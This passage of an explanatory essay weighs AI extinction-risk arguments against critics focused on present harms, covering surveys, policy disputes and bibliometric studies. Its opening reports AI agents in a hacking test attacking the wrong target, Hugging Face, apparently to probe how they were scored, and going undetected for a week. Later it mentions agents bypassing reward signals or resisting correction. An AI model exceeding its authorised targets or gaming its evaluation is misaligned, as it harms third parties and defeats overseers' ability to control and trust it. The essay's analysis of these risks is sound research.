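The incidents provide much less evidence about extinction. Häggström's case for existential risk has three premises: people can build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, they can do so fairly soon, and the machines may have goals that conflict with human welfare unless people take great care. The Hugging Face attack is mostly relevant to the third premise. METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored them, which is a case of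 a system pursuing its objective in a way its developers did not want. Ng's comparison with Mars is now harder to defend, because researchers have real cases of lost containment to study.

But the test involved hacking from the start, so the agents' attack on the wrong target is weak evidence of what agents with other tasks would do. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that they wanted to harm people or gain lasting power. Nor does the attack show that any system could defeat a determined human response. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July, and moved to contain them. A week was a long time for the company to miss this, but people did regain control. That is only slightly reassuring about extinction, because Häggström's argument concerns much more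 capable systems.

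## What do critics say the emphasis on extreme risks leaves out?

Critics say the emphasis on extreme risks draws attention away from the harm done by systems much simpler than AI agents, which hospitals, courts and employers have long used to make decisions about people. They also object that a narrow group decides what safety means, that claims about future systems are too hard to test to be a good basis for policy, and that the emphasis suits the companies selling AI today.

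### Distraction from present harms

Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". They wrote that important institutions already relied on AI, but that researchers had no agreed way to assess its effects on people over time. Meanwhile, thought experiments dominated the public debate, especially ones about superintelligence and about self-driving cars choosing whom to kill.

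Crawford and Calo give the example of a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It usually worked well, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, even though they are at high risk. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so the training records rarely listed them as having needed further care. An engineer could correct the model for asthma, but Crawford and Calo also wanted someone to study the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that shaped the records, since these could hide other errors of the same kind.

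Crawford and Calo called this approach "social-systems analysis". In Chicago, where police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, a study found that police targeted those people more but crime did not fall. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to check the police data against what residents say about policing in their neighbourhood, and to ask whether the police use similar methods to identify officers likely to commit misconduct. They thought existing methods of ethical design were useful but tended to start from the assumption that a system would be built, leaving out whether it should be.

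These cases show that present systems did harm that few people were studying. They are weaker evidence that worry about superintelligence was why so few people studied it. Companies have little incentive to pay for research that might discredit their products, so this research might have been just as rare if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence.

The dispute intensified again in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", as quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). More than 2,000 people signed it within days.

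The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author. The four researchers objected in a reply on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed this on longtermism, a view that gives great moral weight to the far future, and asked for laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products generate.

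The charge that the letter addressed none of these harms goes too far. In the same reply, the four authors agree with the letter's proposal for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, which addresses the second harm on their list. They have a better case that the letter gave these harms too little attention, because the watermarks were a small part of a letter that became famous for its call for a pause.

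An interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that extreme risks might attract more than their share of attention because books by Bostrom and Tegmark contain "wonderful stories", which make the subject easy to talk about. A biased ranking of job applicants makes a duller story, but a risk isn't necessarily smaller because it is harder to tell stories about.

The usual reply is that people can worry about both kinds of risk. The philosopher Huw Price makes this case in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that regulators have to deal with both, so ignoring either would be "tying one hand behind our back". He accepts that time and money are limited, and thinks a joint approach would waste less of them. This is mostly an argument about what people should do, whereas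 the distraction claim is about where their attention actually goes, which researchers can test.

### Three experiments on public concern

The best direct test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They showed people news headlines and then asked them about AI. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

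The three studies drew 10,800 people from an online panel, with samples balanced for gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. Participants rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is in the next ten years, and how large its impact would be.

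The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. A *p*-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by luck alone, so Hoes and Gilardi also report *p*-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | *p* | Adjusted *p* |
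|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
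| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

If the existential headlines distracted people from immediate risks, the effects on how people view those risks would be negative. Six of the seven effects are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which narrowly misses significance after adjustment.

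Study 3 did not reproduce that drop. Working back from its *p*-value gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same effect, so a drop of 0.42 would be surprising. But half the Study 2 sample was British, and each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might matter, so Study 2 is worth repeating exactly.

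Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The existential headlines raised worry about existential risks without noticeably lowering worry about immediate harms, which had been higher to begin with.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with long-term researchers, concludes from Hoes's study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, which is little compared with years of news coverage, and the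 rating scales let them be very worried about everything.

Campaigners have a different reason to doubt that the risk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They also find that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If they are right, campaigners who want public support for limits on advanced AI might do better to talk about present harms.

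### Money, research time and laws

Public concern is only loosely connected to the resources that Crawford and Calo were writing about. Professors, grant officers and legislators allocate those resources, and unlike survey participants, they have to choose between options.

A foundation might spend $10 million a year on audits of systems like the hiring model. If its director reads about extinction and moves $3 million to research on shutting down future agents, the auditors lose 30% of their money. The director may still be as worried about discrimination as before, in which case a survey like Hoes and Gilardi's would find no distraction. If the director instead changes nothing and a new donor who cares only about extinction gives $10 million for the research on agents, the auditors' share of the total falls from 100% to 50%, but none of them loses a grant.

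Finding out whether distraction has occurred requires knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. Grant records could help, especially for donors who changed their priorities after 2014 or 2023. Interviews might too, although donors are not always reliable about what they would have done. The same problem arises with research time. A doctoral student who studies shutdown is a loss to fairness research only if they would otherwise have studied fairness, rather than, say, video compression. Publication counts don't show what researchers would otherwise have studied.

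Legislators also have limited time, though the Lawfare writers argue that some rules against present harms also help prepare for advanced systems. Politicians kept mentioning present harms even when interest in extinction was high, although giving a speech takes a government much less effort than passing a law. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) reports that during Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to "humanity as a whole".

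The 2025 summit in Paris may offer a better test, because policymakers moved away from existential risk there, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. If attention to extreme risks had been crowding out laws on present harms, such laws should have become easier to pass afterwards. A researcher could compare the number and strength of bills on AI in hiring, credit and policing before and after the summit, though a change of government could have a larger effect than the summit.

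In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the literature and conclude that speculation about existential risk is bad for the regulation needed now. They want attention to shift from the worst possible outcome to how people and institutions use AI. Their view of what regulators should look at is coherent, but a review of what researchers assume can't measure how many laws failed because of such speculation.

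### A fatal crash and a list of problems

A research agenda can also leave out present harms by describing them in the wrong terms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three problems from the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues with failures of real systems. One is safe exploration, which means limiting the harm a system does while it is still learning.

Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads to collect data for its algorithms. On 18 March 2018, one of them killed a woman who was crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. News reports concentrated on the software's failure to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. But Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber paid an operator to sit in the car because it expected an experimental car to fail sometimes, and that operator was looking at her phone.

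A researcher working from a list of technical problems might call this "absent supervision" and propose a way to handle an inattentive operator. Uber's managers could already review operators' behaviour and warn them, but they rarely did. A better safeguard would have made little difference if they had neglected it too. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

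Raji and Dobbe conclude from their cases that researchers should study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as design flaws, and should check their lists of problems against real failures. They also argue that researchers should consider everyone a system affects, as well as whether it did what its designer intended. For this last point, their example is Netflix, which wanted better recommendations and released users' viewing records to help contestants produce them, then faced a lawsuit over privacy.

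If the software had recognised the woman in time, she might have lived despite the inattentive operator and the negligent managers, so the crash does not show that the technical problem was unimportant. Raji and Dobbe also chose cases to fit three of the five problems, so their paper can't show how often management is to blame. Amodei and colleagues were proposing research for ML specialists, and it would be unfair to expect them to list every cause of accidents. But the criticism does apply to anyone who treats their list as a definition of the field, because someone using that definition would have no reason to study Uber's managers.

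### Who decides what safety means

In a 2023 article in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that technical specialists should not define safety by themselves. In his summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says they opposed a narrow technical approach and called for research on AI as part of wider social systems.

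The argument depends on safety being partly a question of values. An engineer can measure how often a hiring model wrongly rejects women compared with men, but she can't tell from the data how many wrong rejections are acceptable or whether rejected applicants should have a right to an explanation. Somebody has to decide, and the people with the relevant technical skills are a small and unrepresentative part of the public. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* describes believers in a coming superintelligence as a "small but vocal group" of practitioners and academics, with a broader coalition in the effective altruism movement.

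The four "Stochastic Parrots" authors agreed with the pause letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI. They did not want to leave those decisions to academics either, because they consider many academics financially dependent on Silicon Valley. In their reply on DAIR's website, they want a say for gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, immigrants who face automated border controls, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what AI systems produce.

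It is less clear how the public would take part in AI safety work. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a workshop that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, 2024). A summary by the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society says that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a great deal, but that their exact role is an open question. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford suggested that companies would first have to be more open about how they develop models, so that others could see where the public might usefully step in.

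Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more hostile version of the argument. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper introduced on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that these movements supply much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence and that their values have roots in Anglo-American eugenics.

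Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes the TESCREAL bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. The label doesn't seem to predict what people want done. Yudkowsky, for example, is a leading rationalist who fears superintelligence, while others with similar ideas are trying to build it. We also can't tell from a movement's origins whether an AI agent will resist shutdown. Those origins are more relevant to priorities, since someone who gives less weight to people in the far future has less reason to put preventing extinction first.

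Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the character of people who warn of a danger, unless the attacks bear on their credibility. He adds that those who warn about AI include leading scientists such as Stuart Russell. This is a good answer to the charge that they are cranks, but it doesn't answer Lazar and Nelson, because Russell's knowledge of AI gives him no special authority on how to weigh an unlikely catastrophe against a common injustice.

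Some people on the long-term side accept much of the criticism. In FAR.AI's *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a speaker who works on existential safety says that "AI safety is not purely a technical problem." Others suspect that those who want a broader definition are seeking power of their own. The venture capitalist Mike Solana, quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, says the "confusion of terms" benefits people who care about diversity and are good at navigating bureaucracies. His complaint supports Lazar and Nelson's premise that whoever defines safety gains influence.

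### Claims that are hard to test

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more to the quality of the evidence for extreme risk than to the people making claims about it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development and adoption of useful products, and they expect development and adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

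Some critics call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that further research could show the true risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements could settle which. By contrast, a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects uncertainty about events that have not happened yet, which observation won't do much to resolve.

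Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can usefully quantify the risk from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. In one survey of ML researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. On this view, the 5% reflects the researchers' beliefs and is weak evidence about the risk itself.

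They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government would violate this principle if it required a licence to develop certain models because of a disputed theory of superintelligence, but not if it funded better defences against cyberattacks.

Price answers this sort of scepticism with the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk of a launch nearer one in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch without a large set of trials to settle the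 matter. For AI, Price suggests a limit on the risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights.

A simple formula, which is not from Price, shows how far this goes. Suppose a restriction on AI prevents a loss *A* if AI would otherwise escape control, and causes a loss *B* if it would not, for example by delaying new medicines. If *q* is the chance that AI would escape control, the restriction is worthwhile when

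*q* · *A* > (1 − *q*) · *B*, or *q* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If *A* is a thousand times as large as *B*, the restriction is worthwhile at any *q* above about 0.1%. A forecaster who puts *q* at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can then both support the restriction despite their disagreement.

The formula assumes that the restriction would work, and Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is to dispute this assumption. They think limits on who may develop powerful AI would be hard to enforce and could make catastrophes more likely. If most products relied on a few permitted models, attackers could use a single flaw against all of them, as they did in the 2000s with worms aimed at Microsoft Windows. In that case *A* would be small or even negative, and a low bar for *q* would not help the case for the restriction.

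They prefer "resilience", which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and better screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. They expect most of these to help whether or not superintelligence is possible. Some other measures could help in one case and do harm in the other. Openly available models, for example, spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

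The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Among other things, it disputes their claim that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside. Much of the disagreement is about how careful people are. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine that took orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down.

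The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and briefly went offline, but millions of people continued to rely on it for facts. It also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it.

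The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test, which also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the risks will come mainly from deployment. The attack fits their account of speculative risk better, because researchers learned by observation about a danger that had been largely theoretical.

That account gives little reason to exclude long-term problems from ML safety research. Astronomers took the asteroid seriously and measured its path until they knew more, and testing whether models deceive their overseers is a similar way to learn about misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research on AI risks, and their argument is much stronger against burdensome restrictions than against research. It also doesn't justify companies resisting rules on present products, since, as a review in Jotwell notes, it does not extend to laws against current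 harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### A framing that suits companies

In May 2023, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reports that they included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the most advanced systems. Critics were suspicious of executives warning about their own products.

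The companies' incentives give the suspicion some basis. A law about biased decisions or stolen data would cost a company money this year, while a warning about a future system costs it nothing today and may persuade investors that its technology is extremely powerful. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticises says the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

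The "Stochastic Parrots" authors add that talk of digital minds hides who is responsible. If people believe that the hiring model "decided" to reject a woman, they may forget that one company chose its training data and another chose to use the model. Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the pause letter promoted a view of AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

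Companies' interests differ, however. A six-month pause would have been expensive for the leading developers, though it might have helped rivals who were behind. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that self-interested companies opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024, so at least some firms resisted rules on severe risks when those rules were about to apply to them. Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the focus on extinction distracts from present dangers, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

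A company's motive for making a claim is also weak evidence about whether the claim is true. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Many people who focus on long-term risks distrust AI companies as much as the critics do. The speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety* argues that safety is expensive and a common good, so developers have too little incentive to pay for it. That is a reason for regulation, whether the concern is discrimination or extinction.

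Researchers could test this criticism by comparing what companies say in public with what they ask legislators for in private. The criticism would gain support if firms that warn about extinction regularly backed vague commitments about future systems while lobbying against enforceable rules on hiring, privacy or copyright. If the same firms also lobbied against enforceable rules on catastrophic risks, they would more likely be acting out of a dislike of all binding rules.

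## What do safety researchers study, and with whom do they work?

Critics who say that extreme risks draw attention away from present harms tend to assume that safety researchers spend much of their time on extreme risks. Several teams have tested this assumption by counting papers. Their results were quite different, largely because each team used its own definition of a safety paper.

### Two counts by the same pair of authors

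In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research. They worried that people had come to treat AI safety as work on existential risk. They thought this could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt existential risk resist safety measures in general.

They finished searching two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "interact" or "delete". This produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing work related to eleven influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

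They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe algorithms, or applied only to one specific domain. They sorted the remaining 383 papers into eight types of risk.

| Type of risk, most common first | Example of what the papers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier does badly because some of its training labels are wrong |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a "black box" reached its answer |
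| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system is for |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals diverge from what people prefer |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks a safety constraint while it is learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | The inputs change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent bypasses its reward signal or resists correction |

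The few papers that deal directly with existential risk fall under undesirable behaviour, the smallest type. Researchers in the sample most often developed an algorithm and tested it in experiments. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without any experiment. Few papers reported real-world tests of robots or other physical systems.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that this breadth challenges the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They prefer to see the field as a continuation of safety work in aviation, medicine and other areas of technology. They add that existential risk remains important and that their findings are no reason to stop studying it.

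The review shows that a large literature uses safety terms for everyday failures. But the size of each category depends partly on the search terms, which included "robust" but not "catastrophe" or "fair". "Robust" is the usual word for a classifier that copes with noise, so a search for it will find many papers about noise.

The topic of a paper is also weak evidence of why someone wrote it. Hendrycks and Mazeika defended training image classifiers on distorted pictures as preparation for advanced AI, and a paper on that method would probably count here as work on noise. The same row of the table could include a researcher who fears extinction and one who wants a better medical scanner. The sample also leaves out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much long-term work appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this and advise caution.

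Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) filled part of the gap in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 more, mostly from a list of 35 labs and other sources that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They compared these with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). They found that ethics researchers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

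The same two people described safety research as largely everyday engineering in one paper and as largely anticipatory in the next. The sample changed between the two papers, and the field may have changed too. About 78% of the safety papers in the second sample came from the new sources, and several of the organisations on the list exist to study extreme risks.

The newer sample also uses different inclusion rules for its two halves. The ethics half includes essentially everything the two conferences published, so an audit of a single hiring tool could be in it. The safety half excludes work on a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids. This difference would make ethics research look more concrete than safety research even if the two fields did equal amounts of applied work.

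### Counting collaborations

Roytburg and Miller asked whether the two groups work together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were on machine learning or language processing, and three were on ethics, safety or security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "hate speech" and "facial recognition".

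Keywords alone were too inaccurate. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety list matched 91% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41%. The ethics list matched 80% of the ethics papers, with a false positive rate of 56%. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model reject papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. The language model's instructions gave a paper on gender bias in hiring algorithms as an example of AI ethics, so the study treated the hiring model as an ethics topic from the start.

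Roytburg and Miller still classified each paper by its keywords. A paper with only safety keywords was "pure safety" (44.6% of papers), one with only ethics keywords was "pure ethics" (45.9%), and any other was "mixed" (9.5%). They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper in the sample. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group. It was 83.1%, and they conclude that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

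A small invented network shows how the measure works. Three researchers have written only safety papers, and each has worked with the other two, which makes three links. Three others have written only ethics papers and are linked in the same way. Mira and Noor have written both kinds of paper. Mira has written with two of the safety researchers, one of the ethics researchers, and Noor. Noor has also written with two of the ethics researchers. The network therefore has twelve links, and its homophily depends on how one counts Mira and Noor.

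| Treatment of Mira and Noor | Links within a group | Links counted | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Put Mira with safety and Noor with ethics | 10 | 12 | 83% |
| Keep them separate and count their links as crossing | 6 | 12 | 50% |

This choice matters a lot for the real network, because 2,328 of its 4,564 authors, or 51%, are mixed. Roytburg and Miller don't say how they counted links to these authors, but we can infer it from their figures. They report that 73.5% of links involving a safety author stay within safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author stay within ethics. So for every link between the two groups, there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. Links within the groups therefore make up 4.9 of every 5.9, or 83.1%. The published figure does not include a separate class of links to mixed authors.

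If the calculation had left out all mixed authors, homophily would be 100%, as in the first row of the invented table. No link could cross the divide, because a paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would add its keywords to both of their records and make at least one of them mixed. The calculation therefore most likely put at least some mixed authors on the side they leaned towards, as in the second row. In that case, the 83.1% covers many people who do not focus exclusively on either subject.

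The figure is still well above chance. The two sides are similar in size, so if people chose co-authors without regard to side, about half of the links would stay within one side. Roytburg and Miller confirmed the difference by repeatedly shuffling the labels among authors at random. But the shuffle also removes a link between co-authors' labels that their method creates. Writing a safety paper together moves both people toward the "safety" label, so co-authors would tend to share a label even if they had no preference for their own side. A fairer test would label each pair by the papers they wrote without each other.

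Roytburg and Miller's network of papers largely avoids this problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and one person can easily write a safety paper one year and an ethics paper the next. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared again with about half by chance. This is better evidence that researchers tend to stay in either safety or ethics, though it also suggests that they often work on both.

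Unless most authors in the network have written many papers, the 51% share of mixed authors also means that many have worked on both sides. If authors never crossed over and became mixed only by writing mixed papers, about 18% of those with two papers and 26% of those with three would be mixed. If every paper's label were random, the shares would be about 59% and 81%. Some of the apparent crossing is probably spurious, since an ethics researcher can be counted as mixed for using a word like "testing" or "validation", which are both on the safety list.

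### Do a few people hold the two sides together?

In the invented network, every route from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher goes through Mira. If she changed careers, the two sides would be disconnected. Roytburg and Miller argue that the real network is nearly as fragile. They report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the sides.

Their results rank authors rather than papers. The 5% of authors with the most links lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, compared with 86.4% when the labels are shuffled. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, however one divides it into groups, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with a divide between safety and ethics.

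The distances between authors are similarly ambiguous. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The figure for pairs of safety authors is 23.6%, which fits the idea of a divide. But for pairs of ethics authors it is only 15.0%, lower than for the mixed pairs, perhaps because ethics researchers work in smaller and more scattered teams.

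Roytburg and Miller have since published their code and data with the conference version of the paper, so others could recalculate these results with the mixed authors as a separate group. That still wouldn't show who reads whom. They acknowledge that co-authorship misses this kind of exchange, since a fairness researcher may learn a great deal from safety papers without writing one.

### How a community formed outside the conferences

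A conference database also misses people who exchange ideas mainly on forums. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies how these people formed what it calls the "AI safety epistemic community" and how that community keeps going. An epistemic community is a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The ideas that unite this one are effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), longtermism and existential risk.

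Ahmed and colleagues analysed the community's forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers and its prize competitions. They describe a typical path into the community. A computer science student who cares about ethics joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and starts following forum debates about AI. The student decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in the evenings reads safety papers posted on the same forums. By then the community has shaped most of the student's big career decisions. Its members work in industry, universities and policy organisations.

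Funding helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, gave grants to many organisations, media projects and individuals in the community. The fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues report that the community survived.

In one of the fund's own contests, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote the entries and forecasters helped to judge them. Beckstead, who worked at the fund, announced prizes on the forum of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. Work could also qualify by informing a panel of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Such a contest can be an efficient way to get criticism, but an idea that everyone involved already accepts may never get a serious challenge. After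 the bankruptcy, Beckstead added that the prizes would probably never be paid.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field. Drawing on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which it credits with showing how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation, it warns of a "monoculture" if outsiders can't check the community's claims. According to the subtitle of Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI safety researchers have shed academia's "baggage" by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps also some of its strengths.

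Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in detail and deliberately leave others out. Fairness researchers also have favourite venues, funders and shared assumptions, so without a comparison nobody can say that the safety community is unusually closed. The study also doesn't show what share of safety researchers belong to the community. Ahmed and colleagues chose it by its ideas about existential risk, so it was bound to contain people who hold them. A companion project on the working practices of alignment researchers, mentioned in a Princeton CITP notice for a talk by Ahmed, may describe their daily work in more detail.

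*First Monday* published the study in a special issue on AI and power. As Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's introduction argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said in mainstream computer science. This suggests that the study had a critical starting point, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues' study and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review of 383 papers disagree less than they seem to, because the review left out the forums that the study started from. Most peer-reviewed safety papers could easily be about ordinary failures while a close-knit community worried about extinction has a large influence on companies and governments.

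### What companies publish

Many members of that community work at AI companies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compare research from AI companies with research from universities. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

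The definition of safety research covers work that reduces harms from AI or makes models safer or more reliable, at any stage from design to everyday use. It includes research on bias and policy. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received only its share of the credit.

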